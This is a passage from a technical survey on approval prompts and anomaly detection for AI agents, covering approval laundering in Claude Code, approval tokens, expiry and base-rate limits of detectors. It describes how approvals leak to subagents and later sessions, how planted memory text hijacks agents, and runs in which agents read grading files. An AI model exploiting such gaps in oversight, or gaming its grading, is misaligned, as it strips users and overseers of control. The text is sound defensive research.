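Those five prompts also don't guarantee that anyone will notice the drift. If a user refused each request with probability 0.136, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.864⁵, or about 52%. At the testers' 5% refusal rate after 50 prompts, it would be about 23%. These estimates may be too high, because the testers saw a clearly dangerous command and a small step may not look dangerous. Prompts could help users see the total change by showing the new action next to the one they originally reviewed.

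### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Chained comparison occurs in US medical device regulation. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a device, usually without running a clinical trial, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Once the FDA clears the new device, later manufacturers can use it as their own point of comparison.

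*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the comparisons behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Those devices included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010 because too many patients needed early replacement surgery.

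Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse has a similar history. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan et al., 2017) traced the clearances of 61 devices back to just two products, a mesh from 1985 and a sling from 1996. It found no clinical trial data from the time of clearance, and the first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later. The maker of the 1996 sling recalled it in 1999, but the clearances of later products still traced back to it. The FDA moved this kind of mesh into its highest risk class in 2016 and ordered the remaining products off the market in 2019.

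Officials reviewed each of these devices, but they compared it mainly with its predecessor, and that comparison couldn't supply clinical evidence that the predecessor lacked. A person reviewing an agent's action can make the same mistake by asking only whether it resembles the previous one. Researchers studied these devices because they had harmed patients, and the FDA clears thousands of others by the same route each year, so the two cases don't show how often chained comparison fails.

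### Approvals that reach later sessions and other agents

An approval can also authorise something new when the action stays the same but a different agent or a later session performs it. Wang (September 2026) includes both situations in a broader account of approval laundering. He separates a grant *G*, which is the stored approval, from a later call *c*. The grant records who gave it, which agent and session were present, the tool, and the scope of what the user approved. Four more definitions are needed:

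- *D*(*c*) is true if the call fits the grant, including its agent and session.
- σ is the state of the computer when the call runs.
- *E*(*c*, σ) is the set of effects that the call actually has.
- Perm(*c*) is the set of effects that the wording of the approval permits.

Approval laundering occurs when the host runs *c* without a fresh approval and

*D*(*c*) is false, or *E*(*c*, σ) ⊈ Perm(*c*).

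The left-hand condition describes a call that the grant doesn't cover, such as one from another agent. The right-hand condition describes a call that matches the grant but does more than the grant's wording permits. Wang treats misleading prompts separately because they cause the user to misunderstand the approval from the start.

Wang tested six classes of failure on Claude Code, one of them in two versions. The agent worked on harmless tasks and read no hostile text, but he set up each environment so that a failure was possible and measured how often one occurred.

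| Class | What differs from the approval | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved command reaches a file that the rule doesn't mention | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Argument | An unchanged command has an additional effect | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A later session uses the approval | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Tool, other tool | The agent tries to do similar work with an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
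| Tool, same name | A different program runs under an approved command's name | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A subagent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Semantic | The description for the user omits the file involved | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

Good behaviour by the model didn't always help. In one run, it reasoned that it would be wrong to use its permission to read files as a way to change one, and decided not to. But the approved command had already changed the file.

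The rates describe Wang's test environments and don't measure the risk in ordinary work. He used one product with one model. Every session started with a summary of the previous session, so the runs weren't fully independent. The semantic result comes from an automatic check for the file's name in the description, not from a test of what people understood.

For the test of later sessions, Wang wrote a permanent rule in advance and treated it as left over from an earlier session, rather than approving a command in one session and reusing it in another. Claude Code is designed to keep such rules, and a user who chose "don't ask again" for a project may have expected that. The 100% rate therefore shows that the product works as documented. Calling it a failure depends on Wang's own policy, which limits an approval to the original session and agent unless the user has explicitly extended it.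 He acknowledges that he didn't ask users what they had meant.

The delegation result is more troubling, because a user who answers a prompt may not know that subagents exist. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said it is impossible to see what subagents are doing or which instructions they follow. If the user approved the main agent sending the auditor's email, a subagent could send it again without the user knowing a second agent was involved.

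Later sessions can also be riskier than the original one because hostile text can persist. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises a study by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), who planted instructions in the files that some agents use as memory. These instructions could influence current and future sessions. A permanent rule made in a safe session could therefore authorise an action triggered weeks later by planted text, as in call E.

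### Binding an approval to its session and agent

Wang proposes an "approval token" that stops an approval from travelling. It works as follows:

1. When the user approves something, a program separate from the agent records seven fields: the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. For a pattern rule, it stores the pattern in place of exact arguments.
2. The program uses a secret key to compute a code from these fields.
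3. When an agent proposes a call, the program computes the code again from the call's own details.
4. If no valid token matches, the program blocks the call.

He replayed 118 of the recorded runs to find out which failures the token would have prevented. It stopped all 18 delegation failures and all 20 involving a later session, but only one of the nine argument failures, neither of the two semantic ones, and none of the 20 scope failures. He didn't replay the runs in which a different program used an approved command's name.

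The pattern follows from the definition. The token can be used to check whether *D*(*c*) is true, because it records the agent and session, but not whether the effects stay within Perm(*c*), because the recorded fields are the same whether or not the command does something extra. The perfect score for later sessions also follows partly from the set-up, since Wang gave the stored token a different session from the one he replayed.

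Wang then ran the token live in three delegation tests and three later-session tests, and it blocked the unwanted call in all six. None of the agents finished its task after the block. In the delegation tests, the main agent had been instructed not to run the command itself. In the later-session tests, an agent could have read the file with a tool that the token didn't control. Wang didn't test whether the token would allow legitimate reuse, so how many needless reviews it would cause is unknown.

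If each standing rule needed fresh approval every session, someone who starts three sessions a day and relies on eight rules in each would face 24 approvals a day instead of none. They would face more whenever a new subagent needed its own permission. A host could reduce the number by letting the user choose, when approving a permission, whether subagents may also use it. The host now makes that choice for them.

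The prototype keeps the secret key in a file that the agent's own user account can read, so a deployed version would need to store the key somewhere the agent can't access.

### Letting approvals expire

Expiry limits how long a forgotten rule can remain in force. This matters because users rarely go back to remove permissions.

Suppose a rule expires after *T* days and the host asks the user to renew it each time. If the user stops wanting the rule at a random moment and refuses the next renewal, it stays active for *T*/2 days too long on average. Daily expiry means 365 prompts a year for each regularly used rule, and an unwanted rule stays active for half a day on average. A 30-day expiry reduces the prompts to about 12 a year but leaves an unwanted rule active for 15 days on average.

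But renewal prompts all look the same, so users may approve them without thinking. If a user refuses an unwanted renewal with probability *r*, the average delay becomes

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *r* = 0.136, the catch rate in the tester study, this is about 6.9*T*. A 30-day rule would then stay in force for nearly seven months after the user stopped wanting it. The testers were judging dangerous commands, not renewals, so this number is only illustrative. It does suggest that short expiry periods could defeat their purpose if the extra prompts reduce attention further. A host could avoid some of these prompts by letting a rule lapse only after a period without use, since the user would not be prompted until the agent needed the permission again.

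Expiry also offers little protection against fast changes. An agent can take the ten small steps in the earlier example within a minute, and a script can change an hour after the user approved it. Santos-Grueiro's method of rechecking the relevant facts when an action takes effect is better suited to those cases. Wang distinguishes an approval's expiry time from its session, since an unexpired approval can still apply to a session the user didn't have in mind. His token includes both, but the runs it blocked provide no evidence about expiry because the agent, session or command text didn't match the approval.

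### Deciding which approvals set a precedent

The host must record how it allowed each action so that it can compare new actions only with those the user approved when prompted. If it also compares them with actions that ran because they resembled earlier ones, each automatic approval can again justify the next.

Decisions by a reviewing model fall in between. They count as fresh reviews, but auto mode sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to another. If the host stored such a decision as a precedent, one misreading could authorise a series of later actions. Keeping the model's approvals separate from the user's would prevent this, although the model would then have to review similar actions again. Repeated reviews are less of a problem for the model than for a person, since the model's catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

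None of these remedies would have stopped the scope failures in Wang's tests. Checking for changes since the approval wouldn't have helped either, because the cause of the extra effect was already in place when the approval began. Wang concludes that the host would need to examine a command's likely effects before the user approves it. Zhang and colleagues' effect-bound record is meant to do this.

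## Whether unusual actions can be detected without too many false alarms

Anomaly detection needs only a record of what the agent usually does, whereas most of the tests so far need a record of what a person approved. A program learns what is normal from past behaviour and flags actions that depart from it, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. But "unusual" is different from "novel" in the sense of not being covered by an approval. A standing rule can cover an action that the agent rarely takes, and the agent can routinely take actions that no rule covers.

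Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, in their survey *Anomaly Detection* (2009), distinguish three types:

- A point anomaly is a single item that differs from all the rest. For example, an agent that has only ever emailed short reports sends out an entire customer database.
- A contextual anomaly would be normal in other circumstances. Call E, the approved email repeated during an unrelated task, is an example.
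- A collective anomaly is a group of items that is unusual together, although each item could be normal alone. An agent might often open a client's file to answer a question, but one day it opens 400 of them in alphabetical order.

A detector that examines one call at a time can find only the first type. A detector needs information about the task to find the second type, and it must examine many calls together to find the third.

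### Recording short sequences of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues described an early and influential detector for unusual sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file. A program's code rarely changes, so the same short sequences of calls keep recurring as it runs. Forrest and colleagues expected an attack to disrupt this pattern.

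Their method first records which system calls follow each other in normal runs, and how many places apart. It then checks new runs for pairs that it hasn't recorded. Suppose that the only normal run is "open, read, write, close", and that the detector looks up to two places ahead. It records five pairs:

| System call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write |
| read | write | close |
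| write | close | |

A new run then goes "open, read, read, close". The detector checks its five pairs:

1. "Open" with "read" one place later is in the table.
2. "Open" with "read" two places later is new.
3. "Read" with "read" one place later is new.
4. "Read" with "close" two places later is in the table.
5. "Read" with "close" one place later is new.

Three of the five pairs are new, a mismatch rate of 60%.

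Forrest and colleagues tested the method on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs when the detector examined six calls at a time. Successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates of only 0.3% to 4.2%, but the normal messages had no mismatches.

That zero is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the researchers had added every pair from the normal messages to the database. They hadn't yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use. They tested one harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, and its mismatch rate was 1.8%, higher than the rates for some of the attacks.

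The method also ignores the arguments of each system call. If a host recorded an agent's tool calls the same way, the approved email to the auditor and call C would both appear as "read file, send email", even though C sends the payroll file to a stranger. The host might flag E because the agent made it after reading a web page, but A could trigger the same alarm.

Agents are harder to monitor this way because a language model chooses each step, so two good runs of the same task can differ. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore describes each run less rigidly, as a set of commands, files and hosts. It builds this summary from the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. The summaries distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. Among runs that passed all their tests, the summaries showed unrelated activity in 18% and reading of the grading files in 7%. A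 separate security analysis flagged four of five categories of attack without false alerts, but it checks for things an agent must never do, so it is closer to fixed rules than to a learned baseline.

### When most alarms are false

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare enough. Axelsson illustrated this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases.

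For an agent, let *b* be the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the miss rate. The share of alarms that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. The host uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's reviewing model.

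1. The detector flags 83% of the ten harmful actions, or about eight.
2. It flags 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40.
3. About eight of the 48 alarms are real, which is one in six.

A detector that flagged 7% of 10,000 actions would raise 700 alarms. Even if it caught all ten harmful actions, only one alarm in 70 would be real. Codex's sandbox boundary sends about the same share of actions to review, although it is a fixed limit, not an anomaly detector.

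The table shows what happens if harmful actions are ten times rarer.

| Detector | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false positives, 17% misses | 10 | 48 | About 1 in 6 |
| 0.4% false positives, 17% misses | 1 | 41 | About 1 in 49 |
| Flags 7% of all actions, no misses | 10 | 700 | 1 in 70 |
| Flags 7% of all actions, no misses | 1 | 700 | 1 in 700 |

Reducing false positives helps more here than reducing misses. With ten harmful actions, halving the miss rate raises the share of alarms that are real only from 17% to 19%, while halving the false-positive rate raises it to 29%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,200 harmless actions.

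Axelsson calculated a stricter figure for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, but he relied on research from places like power stations because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

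A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. By the earlier rule, if one alarm in six is real, asking the user is worthwhile when a missed review is more than about five times as bad as a needless one. If one in 70 is real, a missed review has to be more than 69 times as bad. But this assumes that the user decides correctly. If users refused only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they saw, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would stop about one of the eight the detector flagged.

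How much a false alarm disrupts a task also depends on what the host does next. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode leads to a single retry. If each one ended the session instead, long tasks would often stop before they were finished. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

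*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this build-up for detectors that search tool outputs for hostile instructions. One detector flagged 0.9% of harmless outputs but would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1%. The second detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so its performance on ordinary text was a poor guide to its performance on tool outputs.

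### Why unusual doesn't mean harmful

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find intrusions on their networks, despite years of research. One reason they gave is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector may have examples only of normal behaviour, so treating everything else as suspicious makes sense only if those examples cover everything normal.

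Unusual network traffic is often harmless, because normal traffic varies enormously. The same is true of an agent's work. The first time a user asks an agent to prepare annual accounts, the agent may open dozens of unfamiliar files and use tools it has never needed before. These actions are unusual, but they are part of the task the user requested.

Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. A detector can report that an agent contacted a new address, but whether that matters depends on who owns the address, what the agent sent and what the organisation allows. A user who sees only "unusual activity" would have to investigate before deciding whether to approve the action.

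Harmful actions can also look normal. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that plant text in an agent's memory to make it send out private data. The detector flagged sessions in which an agent recalled something from memory and then sent a message. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team does the same thing, and the detector flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions across 13 models. The harmful and harmless sequences differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector was designed not to check. An earlier version of the study measured false positives on sessions containing failed attacks rather than on ordinary work.

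An agent can also cause trouble by leaving out a step. If it skipped a check that the user requires before every email, the remaining steps would still look routine. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that omissions barely change the shape of a run, so methods that look for loops or strange patterns can miss them. Its detector compares each step with a reference built from successful runs.

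### When the baseline keeps learning

An agent's normal behaviour changes as its user takes on new projects and installs new tools. Forrest and colleagues did not allow for this, so a legitimate software update could make ordinary behaviour look abnormal. A host could rebuild the baseline by hand after each change or let the detector keep learning from recent behaviour.

A detector that keeps learning raises fewer false alarms, but it can come to classify a gradual change as normal. Suppose an agent sends slightly more data outside the company each week. Each week looks much like the one before, so the detector adds it to the baseline. After a year, the agent may be sending far more than anyone would have accepted at the start, without having triggered an alarm. This resembles the earlier problem with chained similarity, except that no individual action has to serve as a precedent. The change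 can be innocent, but Axelsson warns that an attacker could also train such a system to classify illegitimate activity as normal.

Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one would reveal the total change. Another option is to let only reviewed behaviour into the baseline. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a baseline with numbered versions and explicit governance rules. The baseline describes the expected stages of work, permissions, communications and mandatory events. The proposal is conceptual and includes no test of detection performance. Someone has to approve each new version, so a host would replace some prompts about actions with occasional reviews of the baseline.

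### Detectors built for agents

Researchers have built several anomaly detectors for language-model agents since 2025, some of which have scored well in tests. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small model trained to recognise plans that don't suit the task or whose steps don't fit together. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of bad cases caught, was between 0.88 and 0.94 on test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans. A perfect score is 1, and standard methods that learn without labelled examples scored no higher than 0.69. The model takes 32 milliseconds per check, which makes it 17 to 27 times faster than the language models Advani compared it with.

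A detector with a high F1 score on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary work if bad plans are rare. Suppose that, on a balanced set, 94% of the detector's alarms are right and it catches 94% of bad plans. Its false-positive rate is then 6%. Among 10,000 plans with ten bad ones, it would raise about nine true alarms and 599 false ones, so only about one alarm in 65 would be real. Advani also tested unbalanced sets, on which the detector caught 86% to 92% of the bad cases, but that figure doesn't measure false alarms.

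Some test sets contain mostly attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined 2,686 runs from AgentDojo, a common test of whether hostile text can take over an agent. Attackers had succeeded in 85.4% of them. If a detector caught 83% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 98% of its alarms on this set would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were hijacked, less than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

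Run length was also an unintended clue, and by itself separated hijacked from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector could therefore seem to recognise attacks when it had partly learned to count steps. An earlier version of the study had also matched some tool calls with the wrong results and cut long results short. Fixing these errors changed the content of 413 runs.

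Reported false alarm rates are often high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that one detector trained on 35,000 synthetic runs flagged 66.7% of harmless data. It also reports an F1 above 0.94 for *TraceAegis* (2025), which compares an agent's actions with templates of normal behaviour. But TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so it suits an agent that handles the same few tasks every day better than a general assistant.

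*OpenClawBench* (2026) uses recordings of real agents working on public test prompts. Its detector flagged 18.2% of cases, but only 14.8% were labeled anomalous, so at least 3.4% of all cases, or about 4% of the normal ones, were false alarms. A language model supplied most of the labels, and people agreed with it on 93.3% of a sample of 300, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers warn that using the detector to block actions automatically could stop legitimate work.

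Anomalies are scarce in real recordings, so some researchers create them. *TrajAD* (2026) alters a step in a correct run and continues the run from there. General-purpose models struggled to tell the altered runs from the originals, while a specially trained model did better. However, these alterations may not resemble the mistakes agents make in practice.

Another approach is to separate false alarms from real ones afterwards. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses runs known to be safe to help find other safe runs among those a detector has flagged. But the safe runs that are easiest to collect never set off an alarm, and they may look quite different from the false alarms.

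None of these results comes from the conditions assumed in the base-rate calculation, where harm is rare and the detector evaluates every action in ordinary work. They also don't show how often users would have wanted to review the flagged actions.

### Asking about unfamiliar or risky situations

Robotics researchers have studied the similar problem of when a robot learning from a person should stop and ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) treats novelty and risk separately. A robot about to place an object on a crowded shelf may have been in that situation many times, but a small mistake could still knock something over.

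Their system gives each situation two scores:

1. For novelty, several copies of the robot's control program, each trained on a different sample of the person's demonstrations, propose an action. The more they disagree, the less familiar the situation is.
2. For risk, another program estimates the chance that the robot will complete its task from there. The risk score is one minus that estimate.

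The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The person supervising it chooses how often it may ask, such as on 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold so that only 1% of past situations scored higher.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. After training, the robot worked without help.

| When the robot asked for help during training | Successes in 100 attempts |
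|---|---|
| High novelty or high risk | 73 |
| High risk only | 49 |
| High novelty only | 49 |
| When the person chose to step in | 57 |

Using both the novelty and risk scores worked much better than using either alone. The robot asked for help because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%, so the total was close to twice the nominal budget. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they were interrupted 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10.0 interruptions and 5.1 tasks with the next-best method that let robots ask for help.

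A host could use the same design for an agent, asking the user about calls that are unlike any they have reviewed and about familiar calls that could do serious harm. The budget would make the number of prompts fairly predictable, but that number wouldn't depend on how many actions were harmful. With a 1% budget for each score, a user could see up to 200 prompts in 10,000 actions, even if none of them were harmful.

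The risk score would also need to change. ThriftyDAgger estimates whether the robot will fail at its task, but an agent can complete a task and still do harm, as Call D does when it delivers the email with the client records attached.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can learn when to ask without first making irreparable mistakes. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

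The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between nearby situations. Let π(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let μ(*x*, *y*) be the chance that action *y* avoids catastrophe there. For some constant *L* and any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the situations. If the agent borrows the mentor's answer from a nearby situation, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance.

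This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the mentor's answer in one gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

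The guarantee also requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent then works as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.
2. It finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If that situation is too far away, it asks. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.

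As the number of steps *T* grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. But this share can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the proven upper bound on the share shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 10% for *n* = 1 but 72% for *n* = 10. A real agent might ask much less often, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

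*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their task well. It also discusses when the assumption that nearby situations carry similar risks can fail. X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot above 3 mm, a description that treated size as a simple scale would break the assumption. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

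Small changes to a tool call often cause such jumps. Suppose a user wants an agent to delete the folder `reports/old`, and the agent considers deleting `reports`, which contains all the firm's reports. If some measure puts these two commands 0.01 apart, and the second would certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid, *L* must be at least 100. If the agent treated calls within 0.05 of each other as familiar, the limit on the added risk would then be at least 100 × 0.05 = 5. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 5 is uninformative. Separating the two commands would require a threshold below 0.01, and the agent would then ask about nearly every small change in wording.

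The alternative is a measure that treats a change of folder, recipient or amount as large and a change of wording as small. Plaut and colleagues require the agent to know only how far each situation is from the nearest relevant one, not its full description. But someone still has to decide which differences matter and build a measure that gets those distances right. For call D, the measure would also have to include the attachment's contents.

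The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the agent is only guaranteed to become nearly as safe as the person it asks. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe. The testers in Anthropic's study approved about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so an agent that learned perfectly from them would learn to run those commands.
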